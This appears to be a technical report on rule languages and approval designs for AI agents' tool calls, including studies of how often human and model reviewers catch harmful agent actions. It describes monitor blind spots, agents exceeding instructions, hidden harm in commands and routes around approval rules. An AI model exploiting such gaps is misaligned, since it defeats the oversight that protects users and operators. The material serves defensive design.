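Suppose one rule requires the shift manager's approval for refunds above €100, and another requires the fraud desk's approval when the customer has disputed the payment. If a refund triggers both rules, both outcomes are "confirm", so the ranking returns "confirm" but doesn't determine who must approve.

There are two simple ways to merge them:

- *All*: the manager and the fraud desk must both approve.
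- *Any*: approval from either is enough.

Requiring all the approvals preserves monotonicity, because each additional confirm rule can only add an approver. Accepting any one approval breaks monotonicity, because a new rule can weaken an old one. If the shop had only the fraud desk's rule and then added the manager's, a manager could approve a disputed refund without the fraud desk.

In RunAgents, an approval entry lists groups of approvers, and its `match` setting determines whether any one group or all of them must approve. OpenClaw uses only the first approval request, so the order in which plugins run determines what the person is asked to approve.

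Agent Policy returns the effect of only one matching rule, so it can drop a required check when two rules match. One of its sample rules requires `manager-approval` for calls with critical risk. Another requires `mfa-verification`, a second proof of identity, when an agent deploys software to production. A critical-risk deployment to production matches both rules, but the engine returns only one of the two effects. The developer could define a combined effect and write a third rule for the overlap, but five kinds of check could have up to 31 combinations.

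Requiring all approvals also has drawbacks. The refund waits for the slowest approver, and a single rejection stops it. If approvals last four hours, as in one of RunAgents' examples, the manager's approval would expire before a fraud desk that took five hours to answer. The language also has to define whether one person may answer for two groups. This must not be allowed if the shop requires two approvals so that no employee can release money alone, but if the finance director outranks the shift manager, her approval could reasonably cover both.

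Each approver also needs to know why the call is waiting. Docker's guards can attach notes to the confirmation prompt, including a `reason`, but if two guards use the same name for a note, the later one in the configuration replaces the earlier one. The approver may then see the reason about the amount but not the one about the dispute. Collecting the reasons in a list would keep both.

### Rewriting first and checking afterwards

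One remedy is to finish all rewrites before running any other rule. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, does this when somebody asks it to create or change an object. After establishing who is asking and whether they may do so, it works in two phases:

1. *Mutating admission*: programs that may change the request run one after another, each receiving the latest version.
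2. *Validating admission*: programs that may only accept or reject the request examine the final version. One rejection is enough to stop it.

Docker Agent has the same structure. Its rewriting hooks run first, and then its guards check the result concurrently. If the shop adds a guard that denies refunds above €500, and A runs before B, the amount is €520 and the guard blocks it. The guard makes the cap reliable, but the customer gets no refund because A and B ran in the wrong order.

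Repeated passes can help. Kubernetes can call a mutating program again if another program has changed the object since its first run. With A and B, though, a second pass doesn't settle the matter, because each rule changes what the other has just produced:

900 → 500 → 520 → 500 → 520 → …

The result is worse for small refunds. A proposed refund of €100 becomes €120, then €140, and keeps rising until it reaches the cap. B breaks the condition that rewriting a call twice must give the same call as rewriting it once.

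The shop can fix this by giving `issue_refund` a separate argument for shipping. B then sets shipping to €20 however often it runs, and A lowers the amount for the goods until the total is at most €500. Writing the call as (goods, shipping), the two orders give:

A first: (900, 0) → (500, 0) → (500, 20) → (480, 20)

B first: (900, 0) → (900, 20) → (480, 20)

Neither rule changes (480, 20), so the passes stop there in both cases. The customer still receives €500, but only because the shop has now decided that the cap includes shipping.

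Repeated passes always end if every rewrite only reduces something finite, such as an amount in cents or a list of recipients. Other rewrites may keep changing the call forever. Kubernetes does not guarantee that passes will continue until nothing changes, so its documentation recommends a validating program for any property that must hold at the end. A rule language for agents needs a maximum number of passes and an outcome, such as deny or confirm, for a call that is still changing after the last pass.

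An older type of Docker hook can rewrite the arguments after the guards have run. Docker then runs the guards and permission rules again, and if one of them newly returns ask, the user must give fresh approval. The earlier rewriting hooks do not run again, so if the late rewrite put a password back into the arguments, the hook that removes secrets would not remove it.

### Rewrites that work in any order

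A language could avoid the problem by permitting only rewrites that commute, which means that they give the same call in either order:

r₁(r₂(a)) = r₂(r₁(a)) for every call a

Two caps can be applied in either order, because applying both is the same as applying the lower one. The order also doesn't matter when one rule deletes outside addresses and another deletes duplicate addresses, or when two rules rewrite different arguments and neither rewrite depends on the argument that the other changes.

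Commuting rewrites also preserve each other's guarantees. Suppose r₁ always produces a call that satisfies policy P₁, and r₂ always produces one that satisfies P₂. The call r₁(r₂(a)) satisfies P₁ because r₁ ran last. It also satisfies P₂ because it is the same call as r₂(r₁(a)), so nobody has to check the combination separately.

The original cap and shipping rules give the same result in either order only for proposed refunds of up to €480. Above that, one order gives €500 and the other gives more. A language that permitted only commuting rewrites would have to reject this pair, even though most of the shop's refunds are small. It would also need a way to tell whether two rewrites commute. That is easy if rule authors choose from a fixed list of rewrites, such as caps and deletions, but no general procedure can decide it for arbitrary programs.

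Checking each call as it arrives is less restrictive. The decision point applies the rewrites in both orders and denies the call if the results differ. Comparing only what each rule does to the original call can miss a conflict. For a €490 refund, A changes nothing, so the rules appear compatible, but B raises the amount to €510, which is above A's €500 cap. Applying A then B gives €510, and applying B then A gives €500, so the decision point denies the call.

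Denying such calls is safe, but the shop would then refuse every refund above €480. Confirm seems better when a competent person is available, because the manager can look at both amounts and choose one. The number of orders the decision point has to compare also grows quickly with the number of rewrite rules, from six orders for three rules to 720 for six.

### Keeping the conflict as a value

Taking the strictest outcome hides disagreement. If the refund team's policy permits a refund and the fraud team's policy denies it, deny-overrides returns Deny, just as it would if both policies denied it. In 2008, Glenn Bruns and Michael Huth proposed a policy language that distinguishes these two cases. It uses the four-valued logic of the philosopher Nuel Belnap, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither.

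For access control, each value corresponds to a set of answers:

| Value | Answers from the policies |
|---|---|
| Unspecified | ∅ |
| Grant | {allow} |
| Deny | {deny} |
| Conflict | {allow, deny} |

One of the language's operators combines policies by taking the union of these sets, so the order of the policies doesn't matter and adding a policy never removes an answer. A separate step then replaces conflict with a definite answer, such as that of a third policy. The shop could deny a refund when its policies conflict, but let the customer service team decide when they conflict about an email. Bruns and Huth also describe ways to check in advance whether a combined policy can ever return conflict or leave a request unspecified.

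Their language has only two definite answers, but the idea extends to more. With allow, confirm and deny, there are eight sets of outcomes, and the shop has to choose a decision for each. Claude Code's ranking and the Azure agent's ranking are two ways to make these choices, and they differ only on {allow, confirm}.

The disadvantage is that the enforcement point cannot carry out "conflict", so someone has to write a final step that chooses an outcome. If that step always chooses deny, the shop gains only a more informative log. Rewrites make the step harder to write, because the set for the €900 refund would contain "change to €500" and "change to €920", and no table can list a decision for every pair of amounts.

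### Suggestions and explicit combinators

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (2005) gives the author more control. Polymer is a language for enforcing policies on Java programs. A policy examines an action and returns one of six suggestions:

- the action is irrelevant to this policy;
- the action may run;
- some other code should run first, and then the policies decide again;
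- other code should replace the action;
- the action should fail with an error, while the program continues;
- the program should halt.

A combinator is a policy that collects suggestions from other policies and chooses what to do. One of Polymer's combinators takes the most restrictive suggestion. Another follows one policy when the action is relevant to that policy, and a second policy otherwise.

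Making a suggestion has no side effects. A policy updates its records only after the system has accepted its suggestion, which keeps rules from counting actions that never happen. For example, a shop rule might permit three refunds per customer each month. If the rule added one to its count whenever it evaluated a refund, a refund that another rule denied would still count toward the customer's limit.

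With Polymer's approach, the shop could write a combinator for its three rules. It would apply C to the agent's original amount, obtain the manager's approval if necessary, and then apply B followed by A. The result is predictable, and anyone can read the order in the code. The strictest-suggestion combinator could not have determined this order, because replacements with €500 and €920 are the same kind of suggestion. Whoever writes the shop's combinator has to know how the rules interact and revise it when someone adds a rule.

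XACML has an optional combinator that prevents some conflicts by evaluating only one branch. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) defines `on-permit-apply-second`, which takes two or three policies. If the first returns Permit, the second decides. If the first returns Deny or NotApplicable, the third decides, or the result is NotApplicable if there is no third. The shop could use the first policy to test whether the proposed amount is above €600, the second for large refunds and the third for ordinary ones. The rules for large refunds and the rules for ordinary refunds would then never fire on the same call. The shop would have to repeat any rule that applies to both, such as the ban on double refunds, or place it outside this structure.

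### Finding interference in advance

Combinators and priorities resolve conflicts between rules that react to the same call. In *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017) point out that rules can also interfere with each other through their effects on a shared resource, and that discovering this during operation may be too late. Their method checks a set of enforcers before activation.

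They define interference as follows. Let Env be the environment, let ∥ mean "running together with", and let ⊨ mean "satisfies". Two enforcers E₁ and E₂ each work alone:

Env ∥ E₁ ⊨ P₁ and Env ∥ E₂ ⊨ P₂

They interfere if the combined system Env ∥ (E₁ ∥ E₂) can violate P₁ or P₂, or can reach a deadlock, a state from which it cannot continue.

In one example, two enforcers act on Android's media player when an app stops. One releases the player if the app has not done so, and the other stops playback if it is still running. Each works correctly alone, but together they work only if playback stops first, because a released player no longer accepts the command to stop. Ranking them by strictness would not help, since both only add an action.

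A shop could have the same problem when an agent closes a customer's account. One rule deletes her stored card, and another pays any remaining store credit back to that card. If the deletion runs first, the payment fails.

The method has four steps:

1. Translate each enforcer from an edit automaton into a form in which inserted actions happen one at a time, so that another enforcer can act between them.
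2. Combine the enforcers into one model that contains every possible interleaving of their actions.
3. Add models of the app's life cycle and of the order in which each resource accepts commands, along with a component that generates every possible sequence of events.
4. Use a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states, to look for a violated policy or a deadlock.

Riganelli and colleagues applied this to 25 policies for ten Android programming interfaces and found interference in five. When they ran the interfering enforcers on a real device with apps that misused the resources, the app crashed in every case. The share may be lower for other rule sets, because they chose interfaces that each have several policies, and many of those policies react to the same event. The analysis also identifies safe combinations. For example, the four camera enforcers cannot all run together,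 but two of them can.

Applying the method to agents would require a model of each tool, including requirements such as a stored card for payments. Android's documentation specifies how apps start and stop, whereas an agent can propose its calls in almost any order. The method already generates every sequence of events, so this difference should not be a major obstacle. Amounts of money are harder to handle because there may be too many values for a model checker to search. The shop could group them into ranges that its rules treat alike. For three rules about a single number, it could instead run all six orders on every whole-euro amount up to €1,000, without a model checker. With rules A, B and C, the result depends on the order for every proposed refund above €480.

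Such a check finds a clash but doesn't resolve it. Riganelli and colleagues leave developers to redesign interfering enforcers. Their analysis also doesn't cover timing, so a set of rules could pass it and still make a customer wait too long for her refund.

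## What the outcomes cost the people who must answer

The shop can make its rules stricter by having more of them return confirm, but each of those rules adds requests to the shift manager's queue. Whether those requests protect the shop depends largely on how many harmful calls she notices among the harmless ones. In one experiment from 2026, people stopped about one in seven of the calls they should have stopped. In another from the same year, they stopped about three in five.

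### The work behind each outcome

Confirm interrupts the manager, who has to stop what she is doing, read the request, perhaps look up the order, and answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed people who supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds per prompt. A refund that requires looking up the order would take longer, and even 8 seconds is too slow for some agents, which Errico says make hundreds of tool calls per minute. At 200 calls a minute, a person would need about 26 minutes to answer the prompts from one minute of the agent's work.

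Deny leaves the work to whoever still wants the task done. If the agent finds a permitted route, the user may never notice. Otherwise the customer writes again, or an employee makes the refund by hand. Halt creates more work because the run also loses its progress, and somebody has to find out which calls had already taken effect before starting again. With defer, the customer waits, but nobody at the shop has to do anything if the missing fact arrives by itself.

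Rewrite and redact interrupt no one, so mistakes may surface late. A customer will probably notice a refund that is €400 short, but nobody may notice that an agent misread a masked field. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a small preliminary study of people who work with agents, reports that participants often decided whether to check further by whether the result visibly worked, and that failures brought them back to active checking. A wrong rewrite that produces a plausible result gives people no such signal. A shop that rewrites calls should therefore have someone review a sample of the rewritten calls, which adds to the staff's work.

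### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what a confirm rule has to achieve. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. For the calls that fire one rule, let

- q be the share that is harmful,
- L the loss from a harmful call that runs,
- V the cost of blocking a good call,
- c the cost of one prompt,
- d the share of harmful calls that the person catches,
- f the share of good calls that she wrongly rejects.

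The average cost per call is then:

allow: qL

deny: (1 − q)V

confirm: c + q(1 − d)L + (1 − q)fV

Suppose 2% of the calls are harmful, a harmful refund costs the shop €500, blocking a good one costs €20 in extra work and annoyance, a prompt costs €1 of the manager's time, and she wrongly rejects 5% of good refunds.

| Outcome | Calculation | Cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.02 × 500 | €10.00 |
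| Deny | 0.98 × 20 | €19.60 |
| Confirm, if she catches 90% | 1 + 1 + 0.98 | €2.98 |
| Confirm, if she catches 10% | 1 + 9 + 0.98 | €10.98 |

Confirm costs less than allow only if

d > (c + (1 − q)fV) / (qL)

which is about 0.2 here. A manager who catches fewer than one harmful refund in five costs the shop more than she saves, even though she does stop some of them.

The rule's condition matters as much as the manager's attention. If the shop asked her about every refund, perhaps only 0.2% would be harmful. Allowing them all would cost an average of €1 per call, the same as prompting her, so the rule would not be worthwhile even if she reviewed every refund perfectly. A narrower condition raises q and sends her fewer prompts.

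The formula treats d as fixed, but the number of prompts may change how carefully people read them. It also leaves out the customer's wait and uses the same loss for every harmful call.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic infers from the 97% figure that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

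That concession weakens the inference considerably. The share of prompts that a person approves is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)

In the shop example, a manager who wrongly rejects 5% of good refunds would approve 93.1% of requests if she caught every harmful one and 95.1% if she caught none. The difference is only 2 points because 2% of the refunds are harmful. If she caught every harmful refund but wrongly rejected only 1% of good ones, she would approve 97.0%, which is more than the manager who caught none. We therefore can't tell from either of Anthropic's approval rates whether users are careful or careless.

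The comparison with plans is also inconclusive. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, which is less likely with a single routine command.

Users' settings are better evidence that answering prompts takes more effort than many people are willing to give. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Of all users, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode.

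Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9%, so some experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect how long people took to change the setting.

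### How many harmful calls people catch

To measure d, an experimenter must know which calls are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

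Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say that it randomly assigned testers to see few or many prompts first, so those who saw more may have been faster or less careful from the start.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made its automatic reviewer the default. But the sample is large, the commands were plainly dangerous, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them, so it would be surprising if busy developers caught nearly all such commands.

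If the shop's manager caught 13.6%, confirm would cost €10.62 per call, slightly more than allowing every refund. Confirm would be the cheapest of the three outcomes only if between 2.9% and 4.0% of the calls were harmful. For a manager who catches 90%, the range is 0.4% to 26%.

Yan's participants did much better. Yan recruited US residents who did not work in software and had them supervise a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. After exclusions, 113 people remained, in three groups.

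| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model, which sent doubtful actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own standing rules, which could say "ask" | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The first group also let 94.1% of the required actions through, so d was about 0.6 and f about 0.06. In the shop's calculation, confirm would cost €6.20 per call if the manager had the same rates.

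Several differences could explain why these people caught more than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so reading the prompts was useful more often. But an unrequested action isn't always harmful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome, while 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

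Some approvals contradicted the participants' own wishes. Before the task, Yan had asked them what the assistant should do in several example cases. In the group with standing rules, 56 prompts concerned unrequested actions for which the same person had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them.

The second group shows a weakness in sending only suspicious calls to a person. The model flagged all 7 unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Fewer prompts did not make the third group more careful either. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third group and the first was statistically reliable.

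People are poor judges of how well they are reviewing. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people who had watched agents face six kinds of attack were no less willing to delegate tasks afterwards, possibly because they had not noticed the attacks.

Researchers studying phones and browsers had already identified some of these problems. Reviewing that work, Yan notes that people overlook or misunderstand app permissions, that whether an access is acceptable depends on its context, and that security warnings have to match how non-experts think about risk. Whether people catch a harmful call therefore depends on the wording of the request as well as on their attention.

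### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files an agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. Commands can run without prompts inside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in permission prompts during internal use but doesn't describe how the company measured it. The remaining prompts concern actions that reach outside the sandbox, so a larger share of them probably deserve attention.

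The reduction is not an error rate, and Anthropic gives no figure for how much harm gets past the boundary. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, an agent in a sandbox with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent with write access to a project can still damage the project's code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network routes.

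The shop can't sandbox a refund, because the payment has to reach the customer's bank, but it can limit the loss in a similar way by giving the agent a payment account with a small balance. If this capped the loss from a harmful refund at €100 instead of €500, allowing every call would cost €2 on average. Confirm with a perfect reviewer would cost €1.98, so the prompts would hardly be worth sending.

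### Approving plans and groups of calls

Plan approval replaces many small questions with one larger one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read plans, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful plans they catch or how many good ones they reject. A plan also leaves out details that the agent decides later. For example, "Refund the kettle and email the customer" covers a refund of €70 as well as one of €60. As with a session grant, a planted instruction can redirect the agent after approval, so the shop would still have to check each call.

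Grouping requests is another way to interrupt the manager less often. If 2% of refunds are harmful and each is independent of the others, a list of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful refund, so she has more reason to read it than a single request. She needs to be able to reject single items, because if she can only accept or reject all ten, stopping one harmful refund also blocks nine good ones, at a cost of €180.

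Yan's third condition is the closest measurement of grouping. In it, one rule covered a whole category of actions, such as spending money or deleting things. This cut prompts by about 40%, but participants blocked fewer unrequested actions than when they answered every prompt. Participants wrote the rules before seeing any of the actions, so the result may not apply to a manager looking at ten actual refunds.

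### A model in the person's place

Claude Code's auto mode has a model answer most of the questions that users used to answer. It works as follows:

1. Reads, searches, edits inside the project and calls that match a sufficiently narrow allow rule go ahead without review.
2. For other calls, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent nor a planted instruction can argue for a call.
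3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the call and decides again.
5. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fourth step reduced the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

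Anthropic also ran the classifier on the commands that its testers had seen, and it blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Outside tests with harder cases gave much worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study in which Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage servers and software. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of them were changes to project files, which the classifier never reviews. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the harm inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run.

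| Measured by | Test | Dangerous cases that got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | not given |
| Anthropic | the 1,053 testers' commands | 11% | not given |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions beyond the agent's instructions | 17% | 0.4%, on 10,000 other calls |
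| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks with hidden harm | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, in Machine Heart's summary | 128 ambiguous requests | 81% | not given |

The classifier does well when the danger is visible in the command and the user's wishes are clear. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. The fifth row may understate what auto mode can do, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI classifier model.

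Two further results in Anthropic's announcement are weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with every permission check off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to prevent.

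In the shop's calculation, a model that misses 17% of harmful refunds, wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones and costs almost nothing to run would bring the total cost to €1.78 per call. That is less than the €2.98 for a manager who catches 90%, because her time and her wrong rejections together cost nearly €2. But if a harmful call costs more than about €1,360, the manager is cheaper. Anthropic similarly recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

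Even a model that missed 81% of bad calls would cost €8.18 per call, against €10 for allowing everything, if it still blocked few good calls. It is therefore easy to justify adding such a model to calls that would otherwise run unchecked. Replacing a confirm rule with the model is justified only if the person answering the prompts catches less than the model does, or if the loss is small. For Claude Code, Anthropic has decided that the model should usually answer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

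### Judging the effects of a call

Some harmful calls look exactly like harmless ones, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart by reading the command. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. Each project defines `clean` for itself, so the command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

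Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding on it:

1. It saves a copy of the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record of what happened into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request.
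5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

To test this, Wu and colleagues paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command. The table compares the information available to the approving model.

| Basis for the decision | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
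|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | none |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Predictions reduced harm further but left false alarms unchanged. On a second benchmark, SABER, median approval time was 3.2 seconds, plus about half a second for the sandbox when the model allowed the command. The tests ran each task once and included no attacker who knew about Caper, such as one whose program does nothing harmful until it leaves the sandbox.

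Letting the agent undo its own mistakes worked less well. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves it to reverse them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks with hidden harm ended badly. On SABER, it left slightly more harm than having no approval step, 21.2% compared with 19.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to stolen credentials that nobody could recall after the agent sent them.

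The shop can't test a refund in a sandbox, but it can work out most of the effects from its own records. The manager's screen could show that the customer paid €60 for order 4417 and that the shop has already refunded €60, instead of "Refund €60 on order 4417?" Wu and colleagues tested models, not people, so the gain for a human reviewer is uncertain. But the fuller message at least shows the reason to refuse, so a manager who spends only 8 seconds on the request might see it.

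## Whether the extra outcomes belong in the rule language

The shop has to specify somewhere that a €150 refund needs the shift manager's approval. It can do this in the rule language, with a rule whose decision is "confirm", or it can limit the language to "allow" and "deny" and program the approval process into the enforcement point.

### A full vocabulary or a small one

Tallam argues for the full vocabulary. A language with Boolean output, which is either true or false, cannot express "modify" or "escalate" together with the new arguments or the person to ask. In the five-plane architecture, the decision on an action a is therefore a record:

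D(a) = ⟨o, P_net, P_id, P_ep, P_data, e⟩

Here o is one of the six primitives. The next four parts are instructions for the network, the identity system, the machine that runs the agent and the data store, and e is evidence for auditors. In one example, the policy lets an agent read a quarterly report, but replaces personal fields with tokens and removes the agent's permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session. A true-or-false result could only have allowed or blocked the whole read.

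Outcomes written as rules are also easier to review than outcomes scattered through a program. Tallam describes a company that requires approval for emails to outsiders. An agent gets around this by sending an outsider a calendar invitation that includes the details. An approval step inside the email tool would miss the invitation, but a rule for every call that can send information outside the company would cover both tools.

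Fatmi prefers a small set of outcomes. Faramesh has only PERMIT, DEFER and DENY, and its decision point never suggests an alternative call. A tool may run only after a PERMIT, so that is all it has to check for. Cedar, Amazon's policy language, has even fewer outcomes. Each policy either permits or forbids, and Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

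The policy engine in *Sapien* also answers yes or no, but its conditions can describe whole sequences of calls. It permits a call only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. The shop could write:

`lookup_customer@rec . issue_refund(amount=PREDICATE(owed))`

The dot means "then", `@rec` stores the lookup's result, and `owed` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with that result. The engine refuses a refund requested before the lookup, and it refuses a €70 refund for the €60 kettle. The agent has to correct both calls itself, whereas other languages might defer the first and rewrite the second.

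Conditions like these can do a lot without extra outcomes. The engine's developers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether each policy left any route to the attacker's goal. They compared the policies with a list of permitted tools for each task, which also can only allow or deny.

| | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by sequence policies |
|---|---|---|
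| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Part of the gain may come from letting the model correct its draft of the sequence policy in a second pass, which the tool lists did not get. Agents with sequence policies completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. The engine also does not replace confirm. Whether a large transfer needs a person's approval depends on whether anyone can reverse it and how much risk the user accepts, and *Sapien* leaves that decision to a separate confirmation step.

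### Answers with room for more

The Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, can return any JSON data structure. A rule in its language, Rego, could return `{"outcome": "rewrite", "amount": 500}`. Tallam's description of existing engines as Boolean therefore fits Cedar but not OPA. However, Rego does not define "rewrite", so the program that receives the result has to implement it.

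The connection between the engine and that program may also discard the details. Microsoft's draft for Agent OS accepts both OPA and Cedar as external engines, but reduces their decisions to a Boolean, the name of an action, a reason and some record-keeping fields, with no separate field for the €500. Changed arguments appear only in the result of the interceptor, the part of the program that checks tool calls. The setting that requires human approval belongs to the same layer, and when it is on, the default interceptor denies the call.

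AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, standardises how decision points and enforcement points communicate, whatever the rule language. Its *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) requires a Boolean answer and allows an optional context object, which might contain reasons, obligations or a request for stronger authentication. Implementers decide what the object means. If the answer is false, the enforcement point must block the call. If the answer is true but the enforcement point doesn't understand the context, it may reject the call or let it run. XACML is stricter, since an enforcement point should block access if it cannot fulfil an obligation.

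In its charter, an AuthZEN subgroup had noted that obligations could require the enforcement point to make its own decisions. The subgroup asked whether to limit this and whether to keep only true and false as outcomes. OpenID Foundation members approved the Authorization API 1.0 specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). A final specification cannot be revised, so new outcomes need separate extensions, called profiles.

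One such profile, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), adds confirm. The decision point returns false and marks the denial as one that an approval could change. The enforcement point then files an access request and receives a handle for tracking it. The denial stands until the decision point evaluates the call again, which it can do after the approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that this profile had become a working group draft, along with one for agents' tools. The second draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), covers a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. It maps a call's arguments to an AuthZEN request, so a decision point can, for example, test the amount of a refund before the tool runs.

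| Design | Possible answers | What gives the extra outcomes their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | six primitives with parameters, instructions and evidence | the architecture |
| OPA | any JSON value | the receiving program |
| Gazitt and colleagues (AuthZEN) | true or false, with optional context | the implementer or a profile |
| Fatmi | PERMIT, DEFER, DENY | the specification; approval screens are left to the program |
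| Cedar | allow or deny, with the policies responsible | the receiving program |
| *Sapien* | yes or no, with a reason | a separate confirmation step, if there is one |

### Getting confirm from a Boolean engine

A Boolean engine can express confirm if the enforcement point asks it two questions. In Cedar, the shop could write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 || context.approved };

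forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { resource.fully_refunded };
```

The enforcement point asks about the same refund with `approved` set to false and then to true.

| Answer without approval | Answer with approval | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | allow | €60 on a new order |
| deny | allow | confirm | €150 on a new order |
| deny | deny | deny | any refund on an order already refunded in full |
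| allow | deny | probably a mistake in the policy | none under these rules |

Two Boolean answers can distinguish three outcomes, though Tallam is right that one cannot. A single AuthZEN request can contain both questions, first whether the action is allowed without confirmation and then whether it is allowed with confirmation. With the option `permit_on_first_permit`, the decision point stops at the first true, so the response is "true" for allow, "false, true" for confirm and "false, false" for deny.

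The second question is hypothetical, so the enforcement point must not run the call based on the answer. The log should mark the question as hypothetical, or it will appear to show permission for a refund that nobody approved. Once the manager has approved, the enforcement point submits the question a third time, with the real approval and current facts, much as Faramesh re-evaluates a deferred call.

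The method also works with several kinds of approval. Let N be the set of approvals that the enforcement point can request, and P(S) the engine's answer when it has the approvals in S. Assume that more approvals never hurt:

if S ⊆ T and P(S) = allow, then P(T) = allow

The enforcement point can then find a set of approvals that is sufficient and contains nothing unnecessary:

1. Ask for P(N). If the answer is deny, no approval can help, and the outcome is deny.
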